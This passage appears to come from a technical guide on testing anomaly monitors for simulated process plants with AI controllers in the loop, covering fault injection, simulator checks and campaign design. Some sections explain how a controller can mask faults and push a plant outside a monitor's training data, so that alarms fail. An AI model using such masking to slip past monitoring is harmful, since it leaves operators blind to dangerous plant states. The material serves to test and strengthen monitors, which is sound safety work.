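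The original program also had a problem with repeatability. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015), in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, found that two runs with the same settings could differ greatly if they used different numerical solvers. The cause was a single random-number generator that supplied both the measurement noise and the random disturbances. Some solvers evaluate the model several times within a step, and each evaluation drew more numbers for the noise. The program then calculated the next disturbance from a different point in the generator's sequence, so the disturbance itself was different.

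A fault run and its matched normal run should differ only in the fault. A solver that adjusts its own step size may evaluate the model more often once a fault begins. If the noise and the disturbances share a random number generator, the two runs would then have different disturbances too. Bathelt and colleagues gave the noise and the disturbances separate random states and made the disturbance calculation independent of the solver. They also added a seed the user can set, eight more random disturbances and a way to scale each disturbance.

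Runs with different seeds also need random disturbances. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* points out that, without them, repeated runs are identical apart from measurement noise. A hundred such runs contain little more information about the process than one. The paper recommends running one or more random disturbances at reduced strength in the background.

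The revised simulator has extra outputs, including composition readings without delay or noise. These readings are useful for scoring a monitor, but the monitor should not receive them, since no real analyser could supply them. The simulator had no direct way to inject faults from a script, so *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) added a module that sets each fault's start, end and size.

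Testers who do not want to run the simulator can use larger data sets. *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (Rieth, Amsel and colleagues) provides one. *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems* (Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn, 2021) describes another, which covers 28 faults of various sizes in six operating modes, with 500 random seeds for each fault. It also includes setpoint changes and transitions between modes, which are valuable for finding false alarms because a monitor may mistake a deliberate change of production for a fault.

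However, recorded data do not change in response to an AI controller's actions, so a test with the controller in the loop needs the simulator. Vyas and Mercangöz also note that conventional fault-detection benchmarks may lack standby equipment, explicit command permissions and independent interlocks. To test language models on the Tennessee Eastman plant, Alhazmi had to build the command interface and its checks. A good score on this plant is useful evidence that a monitor's code works and that its method is competitive, but little evidence of how well it would detect anomalies in a plant with different equipment.

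### Checks before the first fault

Before injecting anything, testers should check that the virtual plant behaves correctly without a fault. Vyas and Mercangöz ran checks of this kind on the acetone plant:

| Check | What testers do | Result in the acetone plant |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Compare what enters with what leaves and accumulates | Acetone balanced to within 0.01 kmol/h in normal steady operation |
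| Step-size refinement | Repeat a run with shorter time steps | A quarter of the usual step changed the tested temperatures by about 0.001 K |
| Loop step tests | Change each setpoint, then change it back | All eight loops first moved the right way, settled and returned; the largest overshoot was 20% |
| Disturbance rejection | Vary the feed and utilities | Cooling water 3 K warmer moved the column pressure by at most 0.011 bar |
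| Trip logic | Compare each trip's action with its documentation | Automated checks compared the two |

Anyone can repeat the first check from the published flows. The reactor receives 100 kmol/h of isopropanol and converts 70% of it, which makes 70 kmol/h of acetone. The top product is 73.2 kmol/h at 94.2% acetone, and the bottom product is 26.8 kmol/h at 4.0%:

$$73.2 \times 0.942 + 26.8 \times 0.040 = 68.95 + 1.07 = 70.02 \text{ kmol/h}$$

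The small difference comes from rounding. A simulated plant can pass this check in steady operation and still lose material when flows change, so Vyas and Mercangöz also checked total material during feed changes, leaks and interruptions of reflux. The acetone balance was temporarily wrong because the model does not track the composition of the vapour in the condenser. The error stayed below 1% of the acetone in the equipment and later reversed. It is harmless for most tests, but it could affect a monitor that detects small leaks by adding up the acetone.

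In the cooling-water test, the valve opened from about 60% to 69% while the pressure barely moved. Testers should look at both signals, because a steady pressure with a motionless valve might mean that the disturbance never reached the process. They should also check how "settled" is defined. The acetone plant's step tests accepted a loop within 20% of the imposed step (or two deadbands), which is much looser than the 2% or 5% common in control textbooks.

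Checking the trips against the documentation cannot reveal a mistake in the trip definitions, because the simulator's developers generated the documentation from the same definitions that the trip logic uses. For a real plant, testers should start from the approved cause-and-effect chart, which lists what each trip does, and drive the simulation past every trip limit.

The solver can also fail to find a solution, which ends the run. The acetone benchmark counts such a run as a plant stop, although it records the cause separately. Testers should exclude such runs from the trip count and repeat them with a smaller step. They should also record the simulator version with every result, because versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the acetone plant have different steam-valve ranges and setpoint limits.

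These checks show that the program solves its equations properly, but not that the equations match a real plant. The acetone simulation passed them even though it runs the reaction in liquid at about 336 K, while industry normally runs it in gas at much higher temperatures. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the substitute chemistry deliberately and present the plant as hypothetical.

A small change to a virtual plant's equations can greatly change what a monitor flags. The original Tennessee Eastman model uses one temperature for the liquid and vapour in each vessel. Chen, Wang and Luo (2019), in *Fault Detection Analysis Before and After Dynamic Model Reforming*, compared it with a version that had a separate energy balance for the vapour. In steady operation, valve positions in the two versions differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Yet a PCA monitor trained on normal data from either version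 flagged every normal sample from the other.

Chen and colleagues then trained and tested a monitor on each version separately. For a change in the reactor's cooling water temperature, T² classified 98.4% of samples correctly in the original version and 60.8% in the modified one. Q's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%. The comparison shows that a match in steady operation is far too weak a test of fidelity. It does not show how the monitor would perform on a real plant, because both versions are simulations.

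### Fitting the monitor to normal runs

Once the plant passes its checks, testers can generate normal data and fit the monitor to it. Vyas and Mercangöz used 3,040 samples taken 30 seconds apart, or about 25 hours of operation. These covered nominal operation, steady running at 70% and 85% throughput, three runs with randomly chosen disturbances, and runs with each disturbance in both directions.

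The limit for each statistic was the higher of the theoretical 99% limit and the limit taken from the training data. This raised the T² limit from 42.1 to 67.9 and the Q limit from 4.78 to 5.07.

The Q limit rose by only 6%, compared with 61% for T². This suggests that normal operation moved the plant far along its usual directions of variation, while the relations between readings stayed fairly steady.

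T² grows with the square of the distance from average operation, so a fault that pushes the readings steadily in one direction must push them about 27% further to reach 67.9 than to reach 42.1. If that makes the monitor miss the smallest fault in the requirement, the team could fit a separate model for each throughput.

The limit of 67.9 may also be less certain than it looks. Only 1% of the training samples, about 30, lie above it. Each simulated disturbance lasts 15 minutes, or 30 samples, so one or two disturbances could have determined the limit. Repeating the fit with new random seeds would show how much the limit varies. Data from the start of each run can also distort it, because the plant is still settling. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* therefore discards the first 36 hours of its Tennessee Eastman example before fitting T².

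The training runs for the acetone plant varied throughput and disturbances, but Vyas and Mercangöz do not list setpoint changes among them. An AI controller routinely changes setpoints, and a monitor trained without such changes may flag them as faults. The normal data should therefore include runs under the AI controller. Testers also need to count false alarms on normal runs not used for training, because about 1% of the training samples will exceed an empirical 99% limit regardless of how well the monitor works.

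## Choosing the faults and injecting them

After fitting the monitor to normal runs, testers can inject faults. The hazard analysis lists the faults, but for an entry such as "pressure transmitter reads low", testers still have to decide which quantity in the simulation changes, by how much, how quickly and for how long. Failures of the AI controller itself need separate tests because they begin with a command rather than a piece of equipment.

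### A catalogue of plant faults

A reading can be wrong because the instrument is faulty or because something corrupted the value on its way to the monitor. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, describes both cases with one equation:

$$y_t = \mathcal{D}_t\big(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t\big)$$

Here x is the true value, h converts it into the instrument's reading, b is the instrument's bias and n is its random noise. D represents whatever happens to the reading between the instrument and the software, and a healthy data link leaves the reading unchanged. Testers inject a sensor fault by changing b, n or h, and a data fault by changing D. Faults in valves, pumps and the process affect x through the equations of the virtual plant.

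Most of the sizes in the table come from the acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz and from Klymenko's benchmark, which samples once a second. Klymenko measures sizes in σ, the standard deviation of a sensor's normal noise. The slow pump and the polluted filter come from HAI-CPS's *Anomalies and Diagnosis*, the documentation for a benchmark of simulated process plants. The delay is illustrative.

| Class | Fault | Change that injects it | Example size |
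|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Bias | b jumps to a constant | −1.2 bar on the reactor pressure |
| Sensor | Drift | b grows by a fixed amount each sample | 0.02–0.08σ a second for 100–300 s |
| Sensor | Extra noise | n grows by a fixed factor | 2.5–5 times |
| Sensor | Freeze | y repeats its last value | 30–200 s |
| Actuator | Sticking | The opening ignores the command | Reactor heater stuck at 1.0 (normally 0.61) |
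| Actuator | Lost capacity | Opening = the smaller of the command and a cap | Hydrogen vent's cap falls to 20% over 10 minutes |
| Equipment | Pump trip | Flow = 0 until the standby pump starts | Feed, reflux, distillate or bottoms pump |
| Equipment | Slow pump | Speed falls by a fixed factor | 75% or 50% of normal |
| Process | Lost cooling | Cooling effectiveness η falls | From 1 to 0.2 |
| Process | Leak | The material balance gains an extra outflow | 100 kmol/h from the reflux drum |
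| Process | Fouling | A heat-transfer or flow coefficient worsens | Filter's pollution coefficient starts at 50% |
| Data link | Delay | y is the reading from d seconds earlier | 60 s |
| Data link | Replay | An old stretch of readings arrives again as new | 10–40 samples, from 50–200 samples earlier |
| Data link | Dropout | No value arrives, or a zero | 5–20 missing samples, or 1–3 zeros |

Measuring a fault's size relative to noise helps testers find the smallest fault a monitor can detect. It does not show how dangerous the fault is, so a test campaign also needs fault sizes from the hazard analysis.

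Klymenko proves that a sudden bias is indistinguishable from a real process change of the same size in one reading alone. If h leaves the value unchanged, adding an amount to the true value x or to the bias b produces the same reading y, so no test on y can do better than chance. A slow drift is likewise indistinguishable from a slow real trend. The exception is a change faster than the process can produce. In Klymenko's simulated heated vessel, the temperature can change by at most 0.02 °C a second, so a jump of 0.5 °C within a second must come from the instrument or the data link.

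Klymenko's detector had this problem. With one signal, it detected 207 sensor drifts but correctly attributed only 2 of them to the instrument. When it also received an independent measurement of how fast the quantity was changing, it correctly attributed 198 of 213.

Each sensor fault in a campaign should be paired with a harmless real change that produces similar readings. If one run contains a thermometer whose reading drifts upwards by 1 K an hour, a normal run should contain a real temperature rise at the same rate, within the permitted range. A monitor that alarms on both may be responding to any change in temperature.

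### Changing the plant or editing the data

Testers can inject faults by changing the virtual plant while it runs, so that everything downstream responds, or by editing existing data. Editing is much easier because it needs no simulator, and the data keep the noise of real instruments. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) edited sensor data from an industrial plant by adding spikes and drifts, setting whole windows to zero to imitate a lost signal, and clipping readings at an upper or lower bound.

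The trouble is that recorded data cannot respond. The pressure transmitter that reads 1.2 bar low shows the difference:

| Signal | Recording edited afterwards | Fault injected into the virtual plant |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reading | Stays at 1.8 bar | Drops to 1.8 bar, then climbs to 2.8 bar by the time the trip acts |
| Hydrogen vent | Keeps its normal opening | Closes |
| True pressure | Stays at 3.0 bar | Rises to the trip at 4.0 bar |

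In the edited recording, the reading stays far below normal for the rest of the test, which makes the fault easy to find. In the virtual plant, the reading moves back towards its setpoint, and the closed vent becomes an important clue. The edited recording also contains no trip, so testers cannot tell whether an alarm came in time.

*Fault Data Injection Detection on a Digital-Twin*, by Chicaiza, Machado and colleagues, shows how a controller reacts to a faulty temperature reading in a simulated solar plant. The controller adjusts a flow of water to keep the outlet temperature at its setpoint. The team drove the simulation with real weather data. From 15:00, they added a growing error to the temperature reading, up to 20 °C in either direction, and compared each simulated day with the same day without the fault.

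When the error was negative, the reading stayed near its setpoint while the true temperature rose above it. When the error was positive, the controller pushed the flow towards its maximum. That also changed the inlet temperature, because the water circulates in a loop. An edited recording of either day would contain none of these changes.

Faults written into recorded data lack the reactions of the plant and its controller, which can make them harder or easier to detect. The monitor loses the plant's response as a clue, but the original deviation stays larger because no controller compensates for it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* wrote its disturbances into recorded data and leaves open whether this overstates or understates how detectable they are.

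*MATERO-RCA* (2026) generates a fault that affects only the observation by changing only the recorded data. For a fault that spreads physically, the simulator changes the underlying state and then recalculates everything that depends on it, including the alarms. In a plant with feedback, a sensor fault spreads physically whenever a controller uses the reading.

Editing sensor values is still suitable where nothing reacts to the altered value, such as a thermometer that feeds no control loop. It is also an easy way to test a monitor on real noise. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses edited inputs to measure how much a forecasting model's error grows when its sensors are faulty. It explicitly excludes cascading and closed-loop effects, so its results cover only the direct effect of faulty inputs on forecast error.

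Testers should also specify which programs receive the bad value. If the transmitter reads low, the control loop, the AI controller and the monitor may all receive the low reading. If old readings replace live ones only on the link to the monitor, the plant runs normally but the monitor has no current data. But a controller that receives the old readings acts on conditions that no longer exist.

Injecting a fault must not add signals to the monitor's input that a real fault would not produce. HAI-CPS simulates a leak by opening an extra valve, and the simulation records that valve's position. Its documentation tells users to remove such channels, because a monitor could otherwise detect the leak from the valve's recorded position.

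### From one mild fault to pairs

A campaign should begin with cases that are easy to check and add one complication at a time. Otherwise, when the monitor misses a fault, testers cannot tell whether the cause was the fault's size, the operating point or a mistake in the injection.

Every fault run needs a matched normal run. MATERO-RCA generates its data in pairs that share commands, initial conditions and random draws. With an AI controller in the loop, the two runs should share the production schedule and the disturbances, but the controller must be free to issue different commands once the fault begins.

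Runs with one mild fault at steady state test the fault injection more than the monitor. Testers confirm that the right signal changes at the right moment, that the plant responds in the expected direction, and that it recovers when they remove the fault.

Testers can inject each fault at several sizes, onset speeds and durations. For the pressure transmitter, the sizes might be errors of 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 bar, with some below the size the monitor is required to detect and some above it. The smaller errors show where detection stops. The largest is useful because bigger faults are not always easier to detect. For example, a reading stuck at the end of its scale no longer moves, so a monitor that responds only to change may miss it.

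How quickly a fault develops can matter as much as its size. In separate tests on the acetone plant, the PCA monitor confirmed three sudden faults within 2 minutes, but took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradual loss of hydrogen vent capacity. Because those were different faults, the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. Injecting the same vent fault instantly, over 10 minutes, and over an hour would isolate that effect.

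A short fault may end before the monitor confirms it, while a long one may stop the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz set each fault's duration with a probe run, in which they left the fault in place and nobody intervened. If the plant stopped, they kept the fault active in later runs until at least 10 minutes past the stopping time in the probe run. If it did not stop, they kept the fault active for 30 minutes. Lost condenser cooling stopped the plant in about 13 minutes, whereas the transmitter error took just over three hours. Ending every run after an hour would have missed most of the transmitter error's development.

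**Other operating points.** The same fault can be harmless at one setpoint and dangerous at another. The pressure loop keeps adjusting the vent until the reading returns to its setpoint. If the transmitter reads low, the true pressure therefore heads for the setpoint plus the error:

| Transmitter reads low by (bar) | True pressure at a setpoint of 3.0 bar | True pressure at a setpoint of 3.4 bar |
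|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.0, at the trip |
| 1.2 | 4.2, past the trip | 4.6, past the trip |

An error of 0.6 bar does not cause a trip at the usual setpoint of 3.0 bar, but it does at the highest setpoint the interface accepts. A team that tested only at the usual setpoint would overestimate the smallest dangerous error.

**Faults during transients.** When throughput or a setpoint changes, normal signals are already moving, which can mask a fault. Testers should start the fault at several points in the transient, such as the beginning and halfway through. Old records often contain too few transients to be useful. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, 3.4% of the 2,796 labelled segments from the real facility were transient, and none was a start-up or shutdown.

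**Pairs of faults.** Vyas and Mercangöz tested three combinations of three faults and seven pairs, in which the second fault started up to five minutes after the first. On its own, a failed distillate pump overfills the reflux drum and stops the plant after about 12 minutes. Surprisingly, when the drum was already leaking, the plant ran for about 37 minutes after the leak began, almost exactly as long as with the leak alone.

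The leak removes 100 kmol/h, more than the 73.2 kmol/h of product that normally leaves the drum. The level controller cuts the product flow to maintain the level, so the failed pump has little flow left to interrupt. If a monitor raises one alarm in such a run, it may have detected only the leak, so testers should not also credit it with detecting the pump failure.

### A worked campaign

The campaign below uses the ten faults from the acetone plant's scenarios. Six can vary in size, and the other four are pump trips, which are all or nothing. The numbers of steps and seeds are illustrative.

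| Stage | Combinations | Seeds for each | Fault runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mild fault | 10 faults | 5 | 50 |
| Ladder | 6 faults × 4 sizes × 3 onset speeds × 2 durations, plus 4 pump trips × 2 durations = 152 | 10 | 1,520 |
| Other operating points | (6 faults × 2 sizes + 4 pump trips) × 3 operating points = 48 | 10 | 480 |
| Transients | 10 faults × 3 transients × 2 starting moments = 60 | 10 | 600 |
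| Pairs | 45 pairs × 3 timings (together, or either one first) = 135 | 5 | 675 |
| Total | | | 3,325 |

The ten faults also give 120 combinations of three, not counting differences in timing. Using the hazard analysis to select a few is more sensible than running them all.

Fault runs with the same seed, operating point and transient can share a matched normal run. If every stage uses the same ten seeds, this campaign needs only 70 normal runs: 10 for ordinary steady operation, 30 for the other operating points and 30 for the transients. But all 1,520 runs in the ladder would then share ten histories of noise and disturbances, so one unusual history could distort a tenth of the results. Shared seeds are good for comparing fault sizes, but testers need many more seeds to estimate how often the monitor detects a fault.

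Testers should also keep the seeds used for tuning separate from those used for the final test. Klymenko did this, and ran the test seeds only once, after finalizing the detector's settings. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of scenario, language model and checking method once, which is enough to compare them on a fixed set of cases but not to show how much the results vary by chance.

Computing time depends mainly on the controller. At the speed reported for the revised Tennessee Eastman simulator, 3,325 runs of four simulated hours each would take about 50 minutes. If a language-model controller made one decision per run and took 7 minutes to make it, the decisions alone would take about 16 days, unless testers ran them in parallel.

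Putting several faults in one long run saves time but makes the results harder to interpret. Klymenko kept injected events at least 420 samples apart, but 47 of the 108 events that the single-signal detector missed still began while it was evaluating an earlier trigger. Injecting one fault (or one deliberate pair) per run avoids this. The start time should vary between runs and leave enough normal operation beforehand for the monitor's averages to settle.

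### Sizing faults to each signal's own range

A ladder of disturbance sizes set in bars for one reactor may not suit a plant that runs at different pressures. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, sizes each disturbance relative to the range of the signal it affects. This let the study apply the same disturbances to the Tennessee Eastman simulation and to a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium.

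Each disturbance is defined by the roles it needs filled, not by particular instruments. An artificial flow oscillation, for example, needs a flow to disturb, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A file for each plant assigns its instruments to these roles. If no instrument fits a role, the disturbance does not run. Two of the nine disturbances had no equivalent in the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

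The size comes from a random draw. Let ℓ be the bottom of a signal's permitted range and S its width. The disturbance's level x is

$$x = \ell + S\,b, \qquad b \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The Beta distribution produces values between 0 and 1, and α and β set its shape. Let μ and σ now be the signal's normal mean and standard deviation, as fractions of the range. In the two milder tiers,

$$\alpha = \mu\nu, \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\nu, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma_\star^2} - 1$$

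with a lower limit on ν that rarely matters. Tier 1 sets σ⋆ to the signal's own σ, so its levels resemble normal operation. Tier 2 sets σ⋆ to one sixth of the range for every signal. Tier 3 uses α = 0.8μ and β = 0.8(1 − μ), with a minimum of 0.1 for each. Both parameters are then below 1, which makes levels near the two ends of the range the most likely. Tier 4 uses the same rule on a range extended by ten standard deviations at each end.

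Suppose a thermometer has a permitted range of 100 to 120 °C, a mean of 111 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Then μ is 0.55 and σ is 0.05:

| Tier | α | β | Where most levels fall | What a simple limit alarm can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9 | 44.1 | 109–113 °C | Nothing |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 104–118 °C | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Near 100 or 120 °C | Only disturbances that leave the range |
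| 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | Towards 90 or 130 °C | Only disturbances that leave the range |

The duration of each change is a base value for its type multiplied by a factor that ranges from 0.15 in tier 1 to 1.30 in tier 4.

The Argonne study tested how much a limit alarm would catch on its real facility without a monitor. The alarm flagged nothing in tiers 1 and 2. For a disturbance designed to push sensors out of range, it flagged 67% of the disturbed samples in tier 3 and 83% in tier 4. But across the eight disturbances that a limit alarm could observe, the median share flagged was zero in tier 3 and 11% in tier 4. Testers therefore cannot leave out the severe tiers on the assumption that existing alarms cover them. Tier 2 is the most useful for judging what a monitor adds, because its disturbances often lie well outside normal operation but do not trigger the limit alarm.

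The tiers measure how unusual a disturbance is, not how dangerous it is. A small change in reactor pressure may matter more than a large change in storage tank temperature. The ranges come mostly from past data, so a plant that has run steadily gets narrow ranges and small disturbances. The method is good for filling out a ladder and for comparing monitors across plants, but it cannot replace the disturbance sizes in the requirement. Testers should record the size of every draw, because tiers 1 to 3 share a range and a tier 1 disturbance can be larger than a tier 3 one.

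### Runs in which the fault has no effect

An injected fault may have no effect. If a tester caps the acetone plant's cooling-water valve at 80%, the plant behaves as before until the pressure loop's output exceeds 80%. Even in the test with warmer cooling water, the valve opened only to 69%. If a monitor raises no alarm in such a run, that is neither a pass nor a failure, because the fault had no effect to detect.

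In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into their tests of simulated robots. Two learned control policies performed six tasks, such as handing over a block and opening a microwave door. The eight types of fault included hiding an object from the cameras, changing its friction and delaying the commands to one arm. For each run, the team checked separately whether the requested change had occurred, whether the robot then faced the intended challenge, and whether it broke a safety requirement.

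Their first experiment contained 1,600 fault runs. Each had a control run, in which the injection made no effective change, and an exact replay with the same settings and seeds. None of the control runs produced a false report of a safety violation, and all 1,600 replays reproduced the safety-relevant behaviour of the original. The logs confirmed the injected change in every fault run, but the results still fell into three groups:

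| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The robot met the challenge and broke a safety requirement | 699 | 44% |
| The robot met the challenge without breaking a safety requirement | 531 | 33% |
| The robot failed the task in an ordinary way, with no safety violation | 370 | 23% |

Counting every run without a safety violation as a pass would give a pass rate of 56% (901 of 1,600 runs). But in 370 of those 901 runs, the logs did not show that the robot had encountered the intended challenge. In the 1,230 runs where it did encounter the challenge, the pass rate was 43% (531 runs).

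Sometimes the injection itself fails. Across the first three experiments, 328 of 1,045 attempts to override the robot's gripper commands did not produce a valid test. Tian and colleagues count a run as invalid if they cannot confirm from its records that the command was overridden, even if the robot behaved safely.

A plant campaign can sort its runs in a similar way:

| What happened | Example | How to count the run |
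|---|---|---|
| The simulation failed | The solver found no solution | Repeat it |
| The records do not confirm the injection | The test file caps a valve at 20%, but its recorded opening is 60% | Correct the injection and repeat |
| The fault was present but had no effect | The loop never asked a valve capped at 80% for more than 69% | Report it separately, as neither a detection nor a miss |
| The fault took effect | The capped valve could not open further and the pressure rose | Score the alarm and its delay |

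The matched normal run makes the last two cases easy to tell apart. The faulty and normal simulations are identical until the fault takes effect, so the first difference between their true values marks that moment. If they never differ, the fault did nothing to the plant. For a data fault that reaches only the monitor, testers compare the monitor's inputs instead. They must sort the runs into these cases before looking at the monitor's alarms, or they could discard a miss by deciding afterwards that the fault had no effect.

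If many runs show no effect, the conditions were probably too easy. Testers could repeat the capped-valve test at the highest throughput and with warmer cooling water, until the loop needs the capacity that the fault has removed. It is also worth copying the control run, in which a fault of size zero should reproduce the matched normal run exactly. If it does not, the injection code is disturbing the simulation, and the monitor may be detecting that disturbance.

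These procedures carry over from robots to plants because they depend only on records that a simulator can produce. The percentages do not carry over, because Tian and colleagues tested robot policies rather than monitors, on short tasks in one simulator, and they leave the transfer to physical robots for future work. Plants run continuously, some of their faults take weeks to develop, and control loops and trips change how those faults progress.

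In a later comparison, the robot completed its task but broke a safety requirement in 82 of the 515 valid fault runs that EAST generated. A plant can likewise meet its production target while the true reactor pressure is above its limit. Testers should therefore use the true simulated values, not production, to judge whether a fault became dangerous.

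## Testing with the AI controller in the loop

A monitor can pass every fault run under ordinary control loops and still fail once an AI controller takes over. The new controller may hide a fault that the old loops left visible, run the plant under conditions the monitor was not fitted to, or itself malfunction. Data recorded under the old loops cannot reveal these problems.

### How a controller hides a fault

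Fault masking occurs when a controller compensates for a fault, keeping the measured variable near its setpoint. All feedback control does this to some degree. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect, which makes the fault harder to detect. According to *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), a controller can hold a system steady until just before the system becomes unstable.

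The pressure loop on the acetone reactor cannot completely mask a transmitter error of −1.2 bar, because the reading would return to 3.0 bar only at a true pressure of 4.2 bar, which is above the first trip at 4.0 bar. When Vyas and Mercangöz injected the whole error at once, their monitor confirmed a fault within a minute. Q rose immediately because the pressure reading had dropped and the related readings had not. T² responded at about 47 minutes, after the false reading had disturbed the reactor.

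The quick detection depended on the sudden start. Suppose instead that the error grows by 0.05 bar an hour. The pressure loop settles in about 33 minutes, during which the error grows by less than 0.03 bar, so the reading stays very close to 3.0 bar:

| Hours since the drift began | Transmitter error (bar) | Reading (bar) | True pressure (bar) | Vent opening, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
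| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 5 | −0.25 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 92% |
| 10 | −0.50 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 86% |
| 20 | −1.00 | 3.0 | 4.0, at the trip | 75% |

The last column assumes that the reactor makes hydrogen at a constant rate and that the flow through the vent is proportional to the vent's opening multiplied by the pressure, so a smaller opening releases the same amount of gas at a higher pressure.

A monitor that reads only the pressure receives a steady 3.0 bar for the 20 hours before the trip. If it also reads the controller's output, it receives a vent signal that has fallen by a quarter. This may not trigger an alarm, because the vent closes by roughly the same amount when throughput falls to 75%, which the requirement treats as normal. The vent opening is abnormal here only because the feed flow is still at 100%, and Q can detect this mismatch if the monitor receives both signals.

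An AI controller may mask faults more thoroughly than a single loop. The ordinary pressure loop moves only the vent, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy might hold the pressure with small changes to the vent, the heating and the feed, each well within its usual range. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a learned corrective controller to a trained policy for simulated robots. This improved performance under every type of fault tested, but such correction also removes some of the evidence a monitor relies on. If a plant's controller has a separate corrective signal like this, the monitor should receive it.

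### Masked faults in the Tennessee Eastman process

*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* simulated three conditions on the Tennessee Eastman plant, with ten runs of ten hours each. The conditions were normal operation, the loss of one reactant feed, and a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. From each run, the study estimated how the reactor pressure, the cooling-valve position and the concentration of one product responded to a test signal on the purge-gas setpoint.

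Although the loss of feed is a severe fault, the responses of the reactor pressure and the cooling valve both stayed inside the bands that covered 95% of normal behaviour. The study then joined the three responses from each run into one vector, measured the distances between runs, and compared the differences between conditions with those from 9,999 random reshufflings of the condition labels. This test found a difference among the three conditions (p = 0.0003), which accounted for 16.5% of the variation between runs. Pairwise tests distinguished the loss of feed from normal operation, but not the cooling-water change (adjusted p = 1.0).

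The cooling-valve position, which follows a controller output, did not reveal the fault by itself. A monitor that includes controller outputs therefore has to check how they relate to the other signals, as well as whether each stays within its own limits. Ordinary PCA did this fairly well here, since Q rose after the loss of feed, although T² overlapped across the three conditions.

The study counts the lack of a response to the cooling-water change as a success because the controller had compensated for the change. For a plant with warm cooling water on its fault list, the same result would be a miss. The test also needs a complete ten-hour run, so it cannot replace an alarm due within 12 minutes. The study used a conventional controller, so the results show that masking is a real problem but not how much worse an AI controller would make it.

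### Operating points outside the monitor's training data

Companies often install an AI controller to make the plant run differently, for example on less steam. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses what happens when a neural network learns from data collected under another controller. Once the network starts to act, it changes the states the system visits, and its training data no longer match them. The proof covers small shifts around a steady state, and the supporting simulation uses an oscillator, not a process plant. The argument applies equally to a monitor fitted to the old controller's data.

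Suppose the AI controller runs both trays in the two-thermometer PCA example 2.7 standard deviations hotter than before, and nothing is faulty. If the readings otherwise vary as they used to, T² exceeds its limit in about 58% of samples instead of 1%. At one sample every 30 seconds, that is about 1,660 flagged samples a day instead of 29.

The team can refit the monitor to data from both operating points, but this makes it less sensitive. For example, the refit might use equal amounts of data from each point, with the limit again set so that 99% of the data fall below it. A fault at the old operating point must then heat both trays by about 5 standard deviations before T² crosses the limit, compared with 2.5 for the original monitor.

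Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured this trade-off on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The plant made its two products, G and H, in equal amounts, in a 90:10 ratio or in a 10:90 ratio. One global autoencoder learned all three modes, and three product-specific autoencoders learned one mode each:

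| Measure | Global autoencoder | Product-specific autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score over 28 fault types (combines missed faults and false alarms; 1 is perfect) | 0.464 | 0.532 |
| Area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| Unannounced mode changes detected, in the global model's worst case | 2 of 9 | All |

Neither design did well on ordinary faults, and the difference between them was modest. The gap was much wider when the plant switched products and the monitor received no signal of the change. In the worst case, a change from equal production to mostly H, the global model missed seven of nine runs because it had learned both modes as normal. The paper's abstract gives this 77.8% miss rate without identifying it as the worst case.

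The study had no learned controller and used legitimate production changes as stand-ins for anomalies, but it is still a useful warning. A global monitor might raise no alarm if an AI controller moved the plant towards the conditions for H while the plant was supposed to be making G. Product-specific models would probably detect the change, but they depend on a correct product label, and a new operating point chosen by an AI controller has none. Their limits also flag 5% of normal samples as anomalies, which at one sample every three minutes is about 24 a day, far above the example budget of three alarms.

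An engineer should confirm that a new operating state is acceptable before anyone uses its data to retrain the monitor. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change of operating regime, retraining on the new normal data and then resuming. Doing this automatically suits a planned change, but if a faulty AI controller caused the change, the monitor would be off when it was needed and would then learn the bad state as normal.

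*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) combines T² with a second index, which tracks the plant's dynamics, to separate new operating points from faults. If the second index rises and then returns to normal after a T² alarm, the method classifies the event as a disturbance that the controller has compensated for and the process as still under control. A transmitter that reads 0.6 bar low could produce the same pattern, because the loop would settle again, but with the true pressure at 3.6 bar. Testers should include this case if their monitor uses such a rule.

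The first test with the AI controller therefore needs no injected faults. Testers run the controller across the full range of normal throughputs, feeds and disturbances and count the monitor's alarms. If the count exceeds the alarm budget, they should refit the monitor before injecting faults. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) similarly recommends that analysts of industrial control systems check whether the detector's reference for normal behaviour is still valid before they interpret its misses. Its case study measured how well attacks stood out. Changing the detector's model lowered this measure from 0.573 to 0.452 under one way of setting the reference and raised it to 0.593 under another.

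### Failures of the AI controller

To test failures of the controller itself, testers leave the simulated equipment healthy and change what the controller receives, computes or sends.

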